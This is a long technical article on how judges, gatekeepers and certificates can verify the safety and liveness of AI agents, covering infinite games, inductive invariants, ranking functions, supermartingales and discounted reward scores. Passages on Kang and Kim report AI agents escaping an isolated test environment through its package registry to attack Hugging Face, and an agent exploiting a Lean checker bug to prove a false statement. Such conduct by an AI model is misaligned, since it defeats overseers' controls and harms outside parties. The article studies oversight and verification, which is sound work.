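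Törmä proves that the winning condition of infinite Hex is Borel. Martin's theorem, which Törmä notes does not need the axiom of choice, then implies that from any starting position, either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. Hamkins and Leonessi had already shown that the empty board is a draw.

### Games that nobody can win by strategy

The axiom of choice makes it possible to construct games in which neither player has a winning strategy. There are as many strategies as real numbers, and the axiom lets one arrange them in a transfinite list so that fewer strategies than there are real numbers come before any given one. For each strategy in turn, one picks a play that follows it and has not already been picked, and awards that play to the opponent. Such a play always exists because the opponent's free choices give as many plays as there are real numbers, and fewer than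 that have been picked. Every strategy of either player therefore loses at least one play.

The construction gives no usable rule for deciding who wins a particular play, so nobody is likely to adopt such a game as a debate protocol by accident. The usual axioms of set theory do not settle some cases between these games and the Borel ones, such as whether all games with analytic goals are determined. Martin proved in 1970 that all such games are determined if a certain kind of very large infinite set exists.

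### What determinacy leaves open

A player may have a winning strategy even though no program can compute one. Blass showed in 1972 how complex winning strategies can be, and Bolan and Tsevas transfer his results to chess. For every hyperarithmetical set of numbers, a program can lay out a chess position in which any winning strategy would let a program decide which numbers belong to the set. If the set consists of the numbers of all programs that halt, a winning strategy would let a program solve the halting problem.

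Restricting the players to programs can even change the result. Evans and Hamkins describe a chess position that is a draw under perfect play but a win for White if both players must follow a program. The position represents an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each fork. Black survives by following a path that never reaches a dead end. König's lemma shows that such a path exists, but no program can compute one. White has one program that beats every program Black could use, whereas the winning program in Rabin's game relied on having its opponent's code.

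A winning strategy may also be too irregular to have a well-defined probability of making a mistake on random data. This is a problem for Bousquet and colleagues, who turn winning strategies into learning algorithms and run them on such data. They prove that if the learner has a winning strategy, it has one for which this probability is well defined, provided that the learner has only countably many moves at each turn and its set of winning plays is the complement of an analytic set.

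The theorems of Gale and Stewart and of Martin also assume *perfect information*, meaning that the players move in turn and see every earlier move. Suppose instead that two debaters each secretly write down heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Neither has a winning strategy, because every choice loses to one of the opponent's choices. But the bidding debate about the aeroplane's wings works just as well with sealed bids, so secret moves aren't always a problem.

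### Games that a finite automaton can judge

Büchi and Landweber proved in 1969 that for games with ω-regular goals and finitely many positions, a program can determine who wins and construct a winning strategy that needs only finite memory. Engineers use this result to design controllers. They treat the system as a player against its environment, and a winning strategy is a controller that meets the specification whatever the environment does.

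The method first translates the goal into a parity automaton, which reads the marks as the players move. Bouyer and colleagues cite the result that a player who can win a parity game can do so without memory, so the winner of the original game needs to know only the current position and the automaton's state. There are finitely many such strategies, so a program can test them all. For each defender strategy, the program searches a finite graph for a loop whose largest number is odd, because the challenger can win only by reaching such a loop. If every defender strategy fails, the challenger has a winning strategy.

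Suppose customers can write to two desks, the agent can answer one desk per step, and every request must eventually get an answer. If both desks receive new requests at every step, an agent that considers only the latest requests makes the same choice each time, and one desk waits forever. Remembering which desk it answered last is enough, because the agent can then alternate.

Outside the ω-regular goals, one side can need unlimited memory while the other needs little. Bouyer and colleagues discuss one such goal, which Chatterjee and Fijalkow studied. For the service agent, it means that the waits between answers stay below some finite bound. The defender never needs memory to play optimally. But if the challenger can choose any finite length for each wait, it can win with waits of 1, 2, 3 steps and so on, which requires being able to count without limit.

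### Endless disputes and finite refutations

Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026), in *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, treat argument itself as an open game. They use a model that Dung introduced in 1995, which consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. A proponent defends a set A of arguments against an opponent. In the version called *strong tenability*, the rules are as follows:

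- Both players keep every argument they have used, and neither may hold two arguments that conflict.
- A player can add only finitely many arguments per turn, although A itself may be infinite.
- The proponent must counter every attack on her position, and the opponent must make an attack that she has not yet countered.
- A player who cannot move loses, and the proponent wins if the dispute never ends.

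The proponent may adapt her defence to the attack. In one example, one witness claims to have seen Miss Scarlett leaving the library by the west exit at the time of the crime, and another claims to have seen her at the east exit. Miss Scarlett can discredit either witness, but the defence witnesses she would call against one contradict those she would call against the other. Her alibi still stands, because a consistent opponent can use only one of the two accusations.

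Andrews and colleagues require a conclusive refutation to be finite, with finitely many arguments at each stage. This makes the game open for the opponent, so one side always has a winning strategy. They also prove that the winner is the same in every standard model of set theory that contains the arguments in question, because the finite moves are the same in all such models. When there are finitely many arguments, finding the winner is PSPACE-complete, so it is one of the hardest problems that a polynomial-length debate can settle.

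Their Theorem 4.8 shows that a set can be indefensible even if every finite part of it is defensible. Suppose the proponent claims that the service agent leaks at some step, and also that step 1 is clean, step 2 is clean, and so on for every step. The opponent replies that the agent never leaks. The proponent can counterattack only by naming a leak at some step m, but this contradicts her claim that step m is clean, so she loses at once. If she had made only finitely many claims about clean steps, she could have named a leak at a later step and won.

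In this example, "step m is clean" and "step m is a leak" attack each other, so both are attacked. The paper's own example instead combines one argument with all the unattacked arguments. It supports only a weaker result, in which each finite part survives the first exchange, because by the paper's Theorem 4.3, adding unattacked arguments to a strongly tenable set cannot make it indefensible. The leak example avoids this problem and gives the full theorem. A judge who examined any finite selection of the proponent's claims would find them defensible, even though the opponent can defeat the whole set with one argument.

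## Judging from a description of the system instead of its play

A judge who cannot settle a goal from the log may still be able to settle it by reading the system's program or an exact model of the system. Either one is a finite text that determines every play the system can produce. The judge can look in it for a *certificate*, a finite object that, once checked, proves a claim about all of those plays. Some systems have certificates even for goals that no revising judge can settle by watching, such as "it leaks only finitely often", but no method gives the right verdict on every program.

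### Why there is no general method

Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x, does harm within s steps. A judge can check any single case by running P on x for s steps. P is safe if Viol(P, x, s) is false for every x and every s. One harmful run proves that P is unsafe, but passed tests rule out harm only in the cases tested. Safety is therefore a Π₁ statement, and its negation is a Σ₁ statement.

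In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) use this difference to compare two events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment escaped through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs written for the proof checker Lean. Kang and Kim argue that in both systems, a statistical model proposed candidates and a mechanical check kept those that passed. An attacker needs only one exploit and a mathematician only one proof, but a defender needs there to be no exploits, which failed attacks cannot establish.

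Kang and Kim's Proposition 1 shows that a model's failure to break a program does not prove that the program has no exploit, even if the model was trained on every known exploit. Let Y be the set of problems that have an answer, such as the programs that have an exploit, and suppose that a program can check any proposed answer. For each problem, a proposer offers a limited number of candidates, and the procedure returns yes if one passes the check and no if they all fail. Every yes is correct, but if no program can decide membership in Y, the procedure wrongly returns no for infinitely many members of Y.

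If the procedure gave only finitely many wrong verdicts, a program could store the corrections in a table and follow the procedure everywhere else. That program would decide Y, which is impossible. The proof requires only that a program computes the candidates and their number, so it holds whether the candidates come from a plain list of all inputs or from the best language model. A better proposer still finds more exploits with the same budget, and the proposition does not establish how common the remaining errors are.

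To apply the proposition to safety, Kang and Kim must show that no program can decide which programs are unsafe. They use the halting problem, much as Nayebi does for catastrophic agents. They assume that at least one program Q does harm, and that simulating another machine before starting Q neither does harm nor prevents Q from doing it. A time limit breaks the second assumption, because a long simulation could use up all the time before Q starts.

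### Rulebooks for a gatekeeper

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must decide from each program's code whether it may run. A *checkable rulebook* is a finite code with a verifier that always stops. The rulebook covers a program if the verifier accepts some certificate for that program. Ideally, the gatekeeper would have one rulebook that covers exactly the permitted programs and another that covers exactly the forbidden ones.

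Pérez-Acle proves that no such pair exists for any of these three rules:

- The program never performs a forbidden operation.
- It publishes the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it receives, ignoring timing.
- It eventually answers every input.

A rulebook can cover exactly the programs that break the first rule, since the certificate can be the number of steps until the forbidden operation, but no rulebook can cover exactly the programs that obey it. For the other two rules, neither group can be covered exactly. For example, if one run has published a value and the other has not, the other may have stopped or may just be slow.

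No exact rulebook can exist for the programs that obey the third rule. For any machine, we can write a program that, on input n, simulates the machine for n steps, then loops forever if the machine halted in that time and answers otherwise. This program answers every input exactly when the machine never halts. With an exact rulebook, we could therefore confirm non-halting for every machine that never halts, which is impossible.

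More generally, suppose a rule depends only on a program's visible behaviour. One side of the rule has an exact rulebook if and only if some program can list finite records of behaviour such that the programs on that side are exactly those whose behaviour includes at least one of the records. These records correspond to good prefixes. "It calls the audit function on input 0" meets this condition, but "it never sends an email" does not.

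Every sound rulebook also fails to cover some safe program about as long as the rulebook's verifier. This program searches for a certificate that the verifier accepts for the program itself, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and be unsafe, so the rulebook would not be sound. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but not covered.

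These results concern one rulebook for all programs. Any particular safe program has a sound rulebook, one that accepts only that program's text. For example, Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the rulebook that accepts only this program is sound by the paper's own definition, though nobody would know it. Pérez-Acle overlooks this rulebook in claiming that none can certify the program unless someone proves the conjecture. Kang and Kim avoid this problem by fixing a formal system before they choose the statement to prove.

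### Finite memory and chosen designs

Real machines have finite memory. A machine with n bits has at most 2ⁿ states, so a judge could in principle check every state it can reach. Kang and Kim correctly reply that n runs into the billions, so nobody could go through them all. However, some proofs cover huge sets of states without listing them.

Pérez-Acle gives a lower bound on checking time that holds even if the gatekeeper only needs to know whether a program performs the forbidden operation within T steps. Any checker that is always right must run for roughly T steps on some program whose length grows only with the logarithm of T. This program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong if it finished early enough for the program to act within T steps.

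Pérez-Acle sets T = 2ᵐ to cover machines with m bits of memory and concludes that "finite does not mean feasible", but the time bound does not show this for m-bit programs. The program that slows the checker down acts only after the checker's verdict, which arrives after about 2ᵐ steps. An m-bit program that has not acted within 2ᵐ steps has repeated a state and will never act, so the program that slows the checker down must need more than m bits. Deciding whether an m-bit program ever misbehaves is a PSPACE problem, and a proof that such problems can take exponential time would also prove that PSPACE is larger than P, which is an open question. Pérez-Acle's memory bound does apply to m-bit programs. It shows that a checker that is always right about them needs at least m bits of memory, minus an allowance for the length of the checker's code.

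The theorems also require a correct verdict on every program, including programs written to defeat the checker, but a gatekeeper can usually demand programs that are easy to check. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can meet its obligations if some checkable list includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the Linux kernel, works this way. It admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

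Pérez-Acle's simulations show how much a checker's accuracy depends on where the programs come from. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all of them. But each of seven checkers that stopped short of a full simulation was wrong about the program written to defeat it, at all eight time limits tried. Code from an AI agent doesn't closely resemble either group, though an agent working against its gatekeeper would produce code more like the programs written to defeat a checker.

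### A small agent checked by hand

Suppose the service agent has a timer that reads 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a confidential customer file that is open or closed. This gives eight states. It starts with the timer at 0 and the file closed, and follows these rules:

| Timer | What happens next | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody writes, and nothing changes | idle |
| 0 | a customer asks for something, the agent opens the file and sets the timer to 3 | request |
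| 3 | the agent reads the file, closes it and sets the timer to 2 | idle |
| 2 | the agent drafts a reply and sets the timer to 1 | idle |
| 1 | the agent sends the reply and sets the timer to 0 | answer if the file is closed, leak if it is open |

To prove that the agent never leaks, a judge must show that the file is never open when the timer is at 1. This claim is true, but a judge cannot prove it by checking single steps, because a step from timer 2 with the file open would break it. The judge needs the stronger claim that the file is open only when the timer is at 3. This holds at the start. The only step that opens the file sets the timer to 3, and the step from timer 3 closes the file. The stronger claim therefore holds throughout every play and rules out the leak. A claim that is true at the start and that no step can break is called an *inductive invariant*.

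To prove that every request gets an answer, the judge can use the timer as a *ranking function*, a quantity that cannot keep falling forever. A request sets the timer to 3, and each later step lowers it by 1 until the agent sends its reply. The invariant ensures that this reply is an answer rather than a leak, so the answer comes three steps after the request.

Suppose the designers let waiting customers write again, and each new message reopens the file and resets the timer to 3. The invariant still holds, so the agent still never leaks. But a customer who writes at every step never gets an answer. The judge can prove this with a *lasso*, a finite path followed by a loop. The path is the first request, which takes the agent to timer 3 with the file open. The loop is another request, which returns the agent to the same state. The judge only needs to check that the rules allow these two steps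 and that the loop contains no answer.

If a system with N states runs for N steps after a request without answering, it must visit some state twice, and it can then repeat the steps between those visits for ever. So if every request gets an answer, it gets one within N steps. A finite log alone can't refute the claim that every request is eventually answered, but someone who knows N can refute it with a log that shows N steps without an answer after a request. This argument fails when the system has infinitely many states. For example, a program that keeps adding 1 to a counter never returns to the same state, so it has no loop of this kind.

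### Progress measures for games

If both the agent and its customers can choose their moves, the judge has to check a strategy. The winner of a parity game needs no memory, so a table with one move for each position is enough. Such a strategy is called *positional*, and a *progress measure* lets the judge check it one move at a time.

Suppose each position has a number, its priority, and the agent wins if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. A progress measure gives each position a list of whole numbers, with one entry for each odd priority, from the largest down. The judge compares lists like words in a dictionary, by their first differing entry. For a move from a position with priority p, the judge ignores the entries for priorities below p. The rest of the list must not increase, and it must decrease if p is odd. Every opponent move must satisfy this rule, and at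 least one move must satisfy it at each of the agent's positions. The agent's strategy is to choose only such moves.

*Succinct progress measures for solving parity games* (2017) gives the standard proof that this strategy wins. If the agent lost, the play would contain a loop whose largest priority p was odd. If we ignore the entries for priorities below p, the list would never increase around this loop and would decrease at least once. It would then be smaller when the play returned to the loop's starting position, which is impossible because that position has the same list each time.

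For example, suppose the service agent must answer infinitely often and leak only finitely often. Positions after a leak get priority 3, positions after an answer get 2, and all others get 1. The first entry in each list can be a limit on the number of leaks still to come, and it must fall at each leak. The second can be a limit on the number of steps before the next answer. It must fall while the agent is not answering, but can rise again after an answer. No revising judge can decide from the log whether the agent meets this goal, but a judge with the game's rules and a finite table of lists can verify that it does.

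*Improvement in Small Progress Measures* (2015) studies an algorithm by Jurdziński that computes such tables by updating the lists until nothing changes. For large systems, the table is too big to be practical, so researchers look for compact functions to use as certificates instead.

### Learning certificates for larger systems

An unreliable method can safely search for certificates as long as a reliable one checks them, because a wrong guess only wastes time. One valid certificate settles the question, so a better proposer helps the search.

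Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, trained neural networks as ranking functions for computer hardware. Their method runs the circuit alongside an automaton that accepts exactly the plays that violate the goal. The network must give each combined state a number that never rises, and that falls whenever the automaton leaves an accepting state. If such a function exists, no play can pass through accepting states infinitely often, so no play violates the goal.

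One example is a buffer that fills up to 7 packets, empties, and fills again. The goal is for it to be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. The ranking function can rule out plays in which the buffer stops becoming full by counting the steps until it is next full. The network learns a function like this from random runs. A logical solver then searches all possible single steps for one that breaks the conditions. If it finds one, that step is added to the training data. Otherwise, the function is a proof for plays of any length.

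The networks had hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons. Giacobbe and colleagues tested them on 194 tasks from ten circuit designs, allowing five hours for each task. Their method completed 180 tasks, compared with 156 for the better of two commercial tools and 117 and 57 for two academic ones. It failed on all ten tasks from the VGA design because training got stuck, while the better commercial tool completed all ten. Such a failure doesn't show whether the circuit meets its goal. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, a follow-up by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, extends the method to inductive invariants, and so to safety properties.

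Language models can also propose certificates. Consider a program that repeats "subtract y from x, then add 1 to y" as long as x is positive. If y starts below zero, x rises at first, so x alone is not a ranking function, and no other linear function of x and y works. But −y falls until y becomes positive, and x falls from then on, so the pair (−y, x) proves that the loop ends. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find functions like this and a symbolic verifier to check them. The verifier also checks that the model has not changed the program to make the proof easier. When a check fails, the model receives the reason and tries again.

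With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, this system proved termination for 333 of 358 C programs, 22 more than the winner of that year's termination contest. All 358 programs terminate, so the result does not measure how well the system recognises programs that run for ever. The method handles programs with a single loop and assumes that integers never overflow. A related system, *LLM2Cert* (2026), found certificates for 40 of 51 test systems, while earlier methods together found them for 19. Only 11 of those 19 earlier certificates remained valid when the checker allowed no change to the conditions.

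A model can also give the right verdict without being able to prove it. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 verification contest. GPT-5 nearly always predicted correctly whether a program would terminate. When it correctly said that a program could run forever, it also had to describe an endless run as a graph with a loop. An independent tool accepted only 41.4% of these descriptions. None of GPT-5's failures were formatting errors. A judge who required a verified description could not use the other 58.6% of those correct verdicts.

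### Systems with chance or continuous states

For a system that makes random choices, the counterpart of a ranking function or an invariant is a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) uses the example of a casino that lends money. A gambler bets $1 at a time on a fair coin but, once in debt, bets on a coin that favours the casino. The goal is for the gambler to be solvent only finitely often, which has the same form as "it leaks only finitely often".

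Suppose a gambler makes $1 bets, winning 50% of the time when solvent and 45% of the time when in debt. Assign the value (9/11)ᵏ to a debt of k dollars, and the value 1 to being solvent. From a debt of k, the expected value after the next bet is 0.45 × (9/11)ᵏ⁻¹ + 0.55 × (9/11)ᵏ⁺¹, which equals (9/11)ᵏ. Since the expected value does not rise, the chance of ever reaching solvency from a debt of k is at most (9/11)ᵏ. A gambler who has just gone $1 into debt therefore has at least a 2/11 chance of staying in debt forever. The chance of recovering n times is at most (9/11)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. Since a solvent gambler betting at even odds eventually goes into debt with probability 1, the gambler ends up in permanent debt with probability 1, although someone watching the bets could never tell which recovery was the last.

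Supermartingale methods have covered more goals over time. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) introduced the first such certificate for ω-regular goals, but it could only prove that a goal holds with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) added certificates for probabilities below 1, with an automatic search for systems described by polynomial inequalities. Abate and Ichtchenko prove that, for systems with countably many states, every ω-regular goal that holds with probability 1 has a certificate. For probabilities below 1, their certificates come arbitrarily close to the true probability. These results prove that certificates exist, but finding one may still be hard.

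Closure certificates suit systems with continuous states, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. A closure certificate is a function of two states that is at least zero whenever the system can get from the first to the second. A judge can verify this by induction, checking only single steps. *Closure Certificates* (2023) adds a condition that rules out endless returns to a chosen region, which proves that the system visits the region only finitely often. The usual search tries polynomials of a fixed degree, and sometimes none works. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026), in *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates*, combine several functions, the first covering what the system can reach in one step, the next what it can reach in two, and so on. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) uses similar functions to design a controller for a goal given as a parity automaton, but the designer must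 know the system's equations.

### What a language-model agent lacks

Each kind of certificate depends on a description that may be hard to obtain for an AI agent at work in the world.

| Certificate | What it can prove | What the judge must know |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive invariant | the system never reaches a bad state | every possible step, and exactly which states are bad |
| Ranking function or progress measure | good events keep happening, or bad ones stop | every possible step, and a measure of progress that no step spoils |
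| Lasso | some play violates the goal | that the system can return to the same state |
| Supermartingale | the goal holds with at least a given probability | the probability of each next state, which must not change over time |
| Closure certificate | the system visits a region only finitely often | equations for the system's steps, or a reliable substitute |

One could in principle describe the language model as an enormous finite machine with random choices, because its weights are fixed between updates and it reads a limited amount of text at a time. The main obstacle is that the agent's next state also depends on customers, websites and other software, and no judge has a list of everything these might do. An invariant can allow for this by letting the outside world do anything, but few useful claims hold under that assumption. Supermartingales need fixed probabilities, but the real ones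 change when customers learn to exploit the agent or its developer updates the model.

Researchers have trained certificates for unknown systems from data, including the neural closure certificates Nadali and colleagues developed in 2024. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that in practice sensors often measure only part of a system's state. The goal may also be unclear. For example, whether an email leaks a secret can depend on what its reader already knows, and no variable in the agent's program records that.

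Kang and Kim identify four sources of risk that remain even with a correct proof of safety. The proof checker may have a bug. Lean's developers fixed several in 2026, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a false statement in two ways. The axioms may contradict each other. The formal definition of harm may not match what people mean by harm. The model may not match the deployed system. In July, the tests of OpenAI's isolated environment covered the package registry only as a way to fetch packages, but agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A valid proof based on that model would not have stopped the agents from escaping.

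Developers can avoid some of these problems by proving claims about a small program around the agent. If the program is a gate that blocks forbidden actions, the proof can allow for any action the agent might propose, so an invariant for the gate holds whatever the language model does. The proof still assumes that every action passes through the gate, and this assumption failed in OpenAI's environment. A gate cannot make the agent answer, but a timer can send a standard reply if the agent has not answered within 100 steps. The timer's countdown is a ranking function, which proves that every request gets a reply, though that reply may only be a promise that someone will look into the request.

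## Discounted per-step scores as a substitute for the final verdict

Certificates require a description of the system, and a complete description is rarely available for an AI agent at work in the world. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, developers usually score each step instead of judging the whole play, then add up the scores, giving later steps less weight. A judge can estimate this sum from a finite log. If the sum could replace the verdict, the judge could check any goal this way.

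### The score and what remains unseen

Let rₙ be the score for step n, a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on the whole log up to that step. The *discounted score* of a play x, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, is

S(x) = (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).

The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so S(x) is also between 0 and 1. After n steps, the remaining weights add up to γⁿ, so the judge knows the final score to within γⁿ whatever happens next. To know the score to within 0.01, the judge needs 459 steps at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 steps at γ = 0.999.

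Two plays that share their first n steps therefore have scores at most γⁿ apart, so S is a continuous function of the play.

In *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) extend safety from goals to scores. A score is *safe* if every false claim that it is at least v can be refuted from a finite log. It is *co-safe* if the same holds for claims that it is at most v. An agent's shortest response time is safe, because one reply in under five steps refutes the claim that every reply takes at least five. Its longest response time is co-safe. Boker and colleagues call a score *discounting* if, for every ε > 0, some fixed number of steps determines it to within ε. They prove that a score is discounting exactly when it is both safe and co-safe, and also exactly when it is continuous.

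This definition covers more than powers of γ. For example, step n can have weight 1/(n(n + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These weights add up to 1, and after n steps the unseen steps have a total weight of 1/(n + 1). The limits below follow from continuity, so discounting more slowly does not avoid them.

### Goals that a threshold can capture

Suppose the judge approves a play when S(x) > t. Some finite prefix of any approved play already scores more than t, and later steps cannot lower that total. Every approved play therefore has a good prefix, so the goal is a guarantee property. If the judge instead approves when S(x) ≥ t, every rejected play has a bad prefix, so the goal is a safety property.

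This second form can express any safety property. Give each step a score of 1 until the log becomes bad, and 0 from then on. A play whose log becomes bad at step k scores 1 − γ^(k−1), and only plays that never become bad score 1. "It never leaks" is the condition S(x) ≥ 1. But an estimate of the score is little help in checking this condition, because at γ = 0.99 an agent that first leaks at step 1,001 scores 0.99996.

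Boker and colleagues give a similar example that contains a slip. They assign 1 to plays that satisfy a safety property and 2^(−k) to plays whose shortest bad prefix has length k. This score is not discounting, because after any number of steps without a violation it could still turn out to be 1 or close to 0. Assigning 1 − 2^(−k) to the plays that violate the property fixes the example.

No threshold on the discounted score can express the goal "it answers infinitely often", whatever the scoring rule and discount factor. This goal has no good or bad prefixes, so it is neither a guarantee nor a safety property. Combining finitely many thresholds with "and", "or" and "not" doesn't help, because it gives only obligation properties, and this goal is not one of them.

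A discounted score also ranks some plays in the wrong order. Suppose S(a) > S(b) for two plays a and b. One new play starts with a prefix of a and then idles forever, and another starts with a prefix of b and then answers forever. If the prefixes are long enough, the new plays' scores are close to S(a) and S(b), so the first scores higher even though only the second answers infinitely often. Any continuous score has this problem unless it gives every play the same score.

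A discounted score can contain all the information needed for the final verdict and still not let a judge reach that verdict from a finite log. Let γ = 1/3, and let rₜ be 1 if the agent answers at step t and 0 otherwise. Then S(x) = 2(r₁/3 + r₂/9 + r₃/27 + …), so in base 3 the score has a 2 for each step with an answer and a 0 for every other step. The agent answers infinitely often exactly when the score has infinitely many 2s. A judge would need every digit to check this, but a finite log gives only finitely many.

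### How closely a score can approximate the verdict

A discounted score can approximate the true verdict on every play, with error bounded below 1/2, only if a finite log always settles the verdict. Suppose the verdict is 1 if a play meets the goal and 0 if it does not, and the score differs from it by at most 1/2 − δ on every play, for some fixed δ > 0. Plays that meet the goal then score at least 1/2 + δ, and the others score at most 1/2 − δ. Once the judge has read enough steps to make γⁿ less than 2δ, the range of possible final scores is too narrow to include both kinds of play, so the log is a good or a bad prefix. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, this takes 161 steps.

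If a goal is not clopen, a continuous score has a worst-case error of at least 1/2, so it does no better than giving every play a score of 1/2. A continuous score can approximate a clopen goal more closely, but a judge can decide clopen goals without a score.

If N steps always settle a goal, it does have a score of this kind. Each of the first N − 1 steps gets a score of 1/2 and every later step gets the true verdict, so the final score is 1/2 plus or minus γ^(N−1)/2. That margin may be tiny, and for "it does not leak in the first 1,000 steps" it is about 0.00002 at γ = 0.99.

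### A ranking that depends on the discount factor

Suppose two service agents score 1 for each step on which they answer and 0 otherwise. The early agent answers for 100 steps and then does nothing. The late agent does nothing for 100 steps and then answers forever. Their normalized discounted scores are 1 − γ¹⁰⁰ and γ¹⁰⁰, respectively.

| Discount factor | Early agent | Late agent |
|---|---|---|
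| 0.99 | 0.634 | 0.366 |
| 0.999 | 0.095 | 0.905 |

Only the late agent answers infinitely often, but the early agent scores higher at γ = 0.99. The two scores are equal at γ = 2^(−1/100), or about 0.9931. Increasing γ to 0.999 ranks this pair correctly, but the ranking is wrong again if both agents switch after 693 steps instead of 100. For every fixed γ below 1, a long enough delay makes the ranking wrong, because γᵏ falls towards zero as k grows.

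Early answers can also outweigh endless leaks. Suppose each answer scores +1 and each leak −1, and the judge approves if the discounted sum is at least 0. Bouyer and colleagues analyse such thresholds using the *gap*, which is the sum after n steps divided by γⁿ. It measures how much later steps would have to lose to bring the total back to zero. At γ = 0.99, later steps can lose at most 100, so once the gap reaches 100, the judge will approve whatever follows. This takes 69 answers in a row from the start, after which the agent could leak at every step forever and still pass.

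Bouyer and colleagues also show that, for whole-number scores from −k to k and a rational γ, a finite automaton can recognise these thresholds exactly when γ = 1/n for some whole number n ≥ 2 or k < 1/γ − 1. In the second case, the first non-zero score decides the outcome. Neither condition holds at γ = 0.99 with k ≥ 1, so the threshold defines a safety property that no finite automaton can recognise.

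*Discounting the Future in Systems Theory* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar, 2003) built discounting into the logic used to specify systems, on the grounds that a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. In such a logic, "eventually an answer" has the value γᵈ if the next answer is d steps away, and a failure of an "always" condition k steps from now lowers the value by γᵏ times the shortfall. The value of "always eventually an answer" is then the minimum of 1 − γᵏ(1 − γᵈ) over all k, where d is the wait for an answer from step k. For the early and late agents this again gives 1 − γ¹⁰⁰ and γ¹⁰⁰, so the formula also ranks them in the wrong order at γ = 0.99. This result is reasonable if late failures matter less, but the formula no longer expresses the original goal.

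### Choosing γ after seeing the game

The delay that reverses a ranking depends on γ, so a designer who knows every possible delay in advance can choose γ so that none of them reverses the ranking. A designer can do this in a finite *Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent moves between finitely many states. In each state, the agent chooses an action, which determines its reward and the probability of each next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

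Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process (MDP) has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy is now called *Blackwell optimal*. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite MDP also has a threshold, called the Blackwell discount factor. Above this threshold, every policy that is optimal for the discounted score is Blackwell optimal, and therefore optimal for the long-run average reward.

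*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) explains why the threshold exists. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, its expected discounted score is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The scores of two such policies are either equal for every γ or cross finitely many times. There are finitely many of these policies, so there is a last crossing below γ = 1, after which their ranking never changes. For an agent that can choose between the early and late schedules, the last crossing is at γ = 0.9931. The argument also works for games in which two players take turns.

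A single γ can work for every problem in a finite collection, because the designer can choose one above the largest threshold. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this observation for reasoning problems with finite horizons. An infinite collection may have no such γ. For example, if the switch between the two schedules can come after any number k of steps, the thresholds are 2^(−1/k), which get arbitrarily close to 1.

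### Turning a parity goal into an average

Blackwell's theorem takes rewards as given, so the designer must first find rewards that express the goal. Jurdziński (1998) did this for parity games by reducing them to *mean-payoff games*, in which one player tries to raise the long-run average weight per move and the other tries to lower it. In a game with n positions, each move from a position with priority p gets the weight (−n)ᵖ, which is positive for even priorities, the ones that favour the agent.

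Suppose the service agent must answer infinitely often and leak only finitely often, in a game with ten positions. As before, positions after a leak have priority 3 and weight −1,000, those after an answer have priority 2 and weight +100, and the rest have priority 1 and weight −10. Both players have optimal strategies without memory, so the play ends up repeating a loop of at most ten moves. One answer outweighs nine idle moves, since 100 − 90 = 10, and one leak outweighs nine answers, since −1,000 + 900 = −100. The average is therefore positive exactly when the agent meets the goal. If an answer scored +1 and a leak −1, a loop with nine answers and one leak would have a positive average even though the agent leaks infinitely often.

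These weights work because the loops have limited length, but that limit disappears when chance affects the moves. An agent that answers with probability 1/1,000 at each step and otherwise idles will answer infinitely often with probability 1, but its average weight is about −9.9. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that, in decision processes with unknown probabilities, rewards without memory cannot in general turn an ω-regular goal into an average while preserving which policies are optimal. Rewards from a *reward machine*, a finite automaton that reads the play and sets each reward, can do this, though how an agent learns from them is a separate problem.

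### Turning an average into a discounted score

The second half of the reduction comes from Zwick and Paterson (1996). A game's *value* is its result when both players play optimally. Zwick and Paterson prove that, for a game with n positions, no random moves and whole-number weights from −W to W, the values of the discounted and mean-payoff versions differ by at most 2n(1 − γ)W.

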